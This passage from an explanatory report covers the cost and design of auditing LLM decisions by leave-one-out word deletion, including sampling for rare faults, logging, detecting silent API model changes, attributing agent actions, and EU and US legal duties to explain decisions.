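For the system that routes 100,000 tickets a day of 200 words each, explaining 0.5% of tickets doubles the calls, because each of those 500 tickets takes 200 calls. On the frontier model this adds about $243 a day, compared with $48,640 for explaining every ticket. A company that would accept only 10% more calls could explain 50 tickets a day word by word, or 1,000 sentence by sentence if each ticket has ten sentences.

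In this formula *n* is the average length of the tickets the company explains, which may differ from the average for all tickets. If customers who complain write 400 words instead of 200, explaining a complaint takes twice as many calls and more than three times as many tokens.

### Random samples and rare faults

If the auditor picks decisions at random, the rate of a fault in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its rate among all decisions. The sample must also be large enough to include the fault. When a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, a random sample of *k* decisions misses it with probability $(1-p)^k$. Keeping that probability below 5% requires

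$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table applies this to 200-word tickets at the earlier prices, without the batch discount.

| Share of decisions affected | Random cases | Extra calls | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 | $2 | $145 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 119,600 | $4 | $291 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 | $18 | $1,457 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,991,200 | $182 | $14,571 |

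For the rarest faults, the calls may cost less than the staff time. Reading 29,956 explanations at one minute each takes about 500 hours.

These figures assume that LOO reveals the fault in every affected case. If it does so in only half of them, the auditor needs twice as many cases. The auditor can roughly estimate the share of affected cases in which LOO reveals the fault by planting one, as in the audit before launch.

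The company should also consider how many people a fault will affect before the auditor sees an example. If the company explains a random fraction *f* of decisions, a fault will affect about 3/*f* decisions before the auditor has a 95% chance of having sampled one of them. At 0.5% that is about 600 decisions, which a company might accept if they are misrouted tickets but not if they are wrongly refused loans. The number is the same for common and rare faults, but a fault in 1% of tickets reaches it in less than a day, while a fault in 0.01% of tickets takes two months.

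### Selecting by risk, confidence or complaint

An auditor who can guess where the faults are will find more of them with the same number of calls. Suppose the ticket router has low confidence in 5% of tickets, and a fault affects 8% of these and 0.5% of the others. Overall, it affects 0.875% of tickets. The table compares two ways to choose 500 of a day's tickets.

| | 500 at random | 250 low-confidence, 250 others |
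|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faults found | 4.4 | 21.3 |
| Expected rate in the sample | 0.88% | 4.25% |
| Expected rate after reweighting | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.42 points | 0.43 points |

The mixed sample contains almost five times as many faults, so its raw rate is far too high. The auditor can correct this by giving more weight to the tickets that were less likely to enter the sample:

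$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *M* is the total number of decisions, $y_i$ is 1 if explained decision *i* has the fault and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the auditor selects decision *i*. Each low-confidence ticket in the sample counts as 20 tickets, and each other ticket counts as 380.

In this example, the auditor finds many more faults and loses almost no precision. If the auditor moved more of the budget to low-confidence tickets, auditing 450 of them and 50 others, they would expect to find 36 faults, but the standard error would rise to 0.95 points, which is more than the rate itself.

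Reweighting works only if every decision had some chance of selection and the company recorded that chance. If the auditor explains only low-confidence tickets, the auditor can't use the results to estimate how often the fault occurs in the rest.

Selecting decisions with low confidence can also miss serious faults. The screening model that rejected an older applicant with a probability of 0.9 was confident, so this rule would have skipped the case. Selecting decisions by what is at stake, for example by explaining more refusals than approvals, would be more likely to catch it.

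Complaints point to cases where someone already suspects a mistake, but people can complain only about what they notice. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why an algorithm decided against them can't challenge an unfair decision. An applicant rejected because of age may never suspect it. A company that explains decisions only after a complaint or a request will miss many hidden faults. It also can't correct the fault rates it estimates from those cases, because it doesn't know how likely each affected person was to come forward.

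### What to log

To explain a decision later, the auditor has to be able to repeat it. The log should contain:

- the exact text the model received, including any retrieved documents
- the prompt
- the provider and model version
- settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the output, with its probability if the provider returns one
- the date and time

The customer's current record cannot replace the exact text, because the customer may have edited the record or the system may have shortened it before sending it.

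Storing the log is cheap. If the company stores each version of the prompt only once, 100,000 tickets a day take up roughly 120 megabytes, at about six bytes per word. Handling the personal data in the log is harder, because the company has to restrict access and decide when to delete the log. Once it deletes the log, it can no longer explain the decisions recorded there.

Before deleting any words, the auditor should send the full input again and compare the result with the log. Suppose the logged probability was 0.86 and the new one is 0.70, a larger difference than normal variation between calls. The model or its configuration has probably changed, so deleting words now would test the new system. Subtracting the new results from the old 0.86 would also add 0.16 to every score, so a word with no effect would appear to matter.

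Unlike a company that runs an open-weight model, an API customer can't keep a copy of an old version. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the customer should therefore first explain any decisions that people may still challenge.

### Detecting a change of model

Providers don't always announce changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers typically offer endpoints tied to a fixed model version, but users have no practical way to check that the model stays the same. Infrastructure faults can also change responses, as a new model would. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak.

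For models that return log probabilities, Chauvin and Le Merrer's group developed a cheap test. The auditor sends the letter "x" ten times, requesting one output token each time, and averages the log probability of each possible token. The auditor repeats this later, compares the averages, and reshuffles the results to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year and provide a new set of ten every ten hours. However, only 23% of the endpoints the group could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

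*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to detect model changes from text output alone. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. With a border input, the first token varies from call to call because of rounding and server conditions. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

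To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose answer changes between repeats. The auditor then sends five of them 50 times each to record how often each answer occurs. Every later check takes 15 calls, three for each prompt.

The researchers tested the method on small open models that they had altered by known amounts. They measured the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method reached 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier text-only method at the same cost. The method still reached 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

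They also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, the redirection of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Eight changes in that time is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint a year. The earlier study, using log probabilities, found between 0.8 and 2.2 a year at six providers.

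Such frequent changes limit how rare a fault an auditor can find, because cases from the old model don't count towards a sample of the new one. At 50 explanations a day, collecting the 29,956 cases in the table would take more than a year and a half, and the model would probably have changed several times by then.

The text-only method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a wider search of 131, the researchers found border inputs for 78%. They had chosen mostly cheap endpoints, so the result may not hold for frontier models. The method is especially hard to use on models that always reason before answering, because reasoning tokens add to the price of each check, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning. For such models, a company could regularly resend a fixed set of its own tickets and compare the answers.

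Hourly tests at a 5% significance level would also produce about 438 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. In the live trial, the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. A company could similarly wait for several positive results before acting.

A confirmed change should trigger a new audit, which can start with 50 logged tickets. Repeating their LOO explanations takes 10,050 calls and shows whether the same words still rank first. Comparing only the labels would take 50 calls but could miss a change in the explanations. If the rankings differ by more than they do between repeated runs on one model, the company should repeat the full audit. It should also do so when it changes its own prompt, since it knows about that change without a detector.

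### Long agent records

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Its record contains user messages, tool results and its own actions, and an auditor may need to know what led to one action, such as cancelling a flight booking. LOO can delete each earlier step in turn, with one call per deletion, but every action needs its own set of deletions. In a record of 40 steps where every second step is an action, explaining all 20 actions takes 400 calls, many of them with long inputs.

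*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) proposed using small open models to read the record without calling the agent. The auditor asks a specific question, such as which policy rule governed the cancellation. The small model compares the agent's real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question. Gradients show which steps most affect the model's preference between the two, and steps whose wording resembles the question get extra weight. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the record is.

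The researchers tested the method on 1,041 questions about records from GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the step or policy rule that an action came from.

| Method | Correct source | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| LOO on Granite 3.3 2B | 32% | 12.9 |
| Gradient method on Granite 3.3 2B | 57% | 2.8 |
| Gradient method on three small models | 64% | 7.4 |
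| GPT-4.1 reading the record | 57% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the record | 60% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the record | 56% | 36.9 |

The version with three small models uses a fourth, with 4 billion parameters, to choose among their answers when they disagree. The timings compare one local graphics processor with commercial APIs, so they show how long an auditor would wait but not how much computation each method needs. The commercial models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. LOO did better on another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, finding the correct source 45% of the time, compared with 38% for the gradient method.

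Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. The combined method identified the governing policy rule 86% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It traced a value such as a postcode to its source only 37% of the time, compared with 68% for Sonnet. In most of its errors on these tracing questions, it chose a later step that repeated the value. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the full benchmark for having another plausible source, so some questions may have had more than one reasonable answer.

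Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the basis of an action in the visible record, not what caused the agent to act. Their LOO results don't show the cause either, because they come from small models rather than the agent. An auditor could use the fast method to choose three likely steps, then call the real agent again with each step deleted in turn. This takes three calls if the log contains the original action and the agent behaves consistently.

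### Duties to explain individual decisions

A sample doesn't help someone who was refused a loan or a job and wants to know why, unless their case is in it. Where the law gives that person a right to reasons, the company can't meet its duty by auditing other people's decisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates such a right for decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention tokens, words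 or any explanation method.

Article 86 does not require explanations to be consistent or auditable, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Act requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable". A ranked list of words might not satisfy the article, because the list wouldn't show whether a person reviewed the model's output or how much weight the output had in the decision.

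Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for these organisations, explains that they must answer requests from affected people themselves, using the information the provider supplies. Article 13 doesn't require token-level explanations either.

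Articles 13 and 86 have different application dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 keeps the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems were also postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems in service before the new date until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. It is therefore unclear how much use an applicant can make of Article 86 in December 2026.

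Some applicants in the EU already have a right to an explanation without Article 86. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people this right for some automated decisions, and that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has for decades required lenders that refuse credit either to state the specific principal reasons or to tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule doesn't require token-level explanations, and "income too low for the amount requested" is a more useful reason than a list of words. Federal law doesn't generally require employers to give reasons to rejected applicants, but an employer that rejects someone because of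 a background report must provide a copy of the report.

These duties limit the claim that LOO suits selective auditing, but they don't refute it. A company needs separate budgets for finding faults across all its decisions and for answering the people it refuses, and the second may be small. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications of 200 words a day and refuses 300. Explaining every refusal word by word would multiply its model calls by 61 but add only about $146 a day on the frontier model. If 5% of refused applicants asked for reasons, explaining only their cases would add about $7 a day.

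Deleting whole facts is usually a better way to find those reasons than deleting single words. If the application contains 20 separate facts, the lender can delete every mention of one fact at a time, which takes 20 calls. This also avoids the error that occurs when a fact appears twice and only one mention is deleted. A person should then check the result against the lending rules before sending it, since the model's score may be only one part of the decision.

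A random audit can still help people outside the sample. If it shows that a screening model scores applicants lower because of their age, the company can search its log for rejected applicants whose age was visible, remove every sign of age from their applications, and rerun the model once on each. Anyone whose result changes is owed a new decision, even if they never asked for an explanation.
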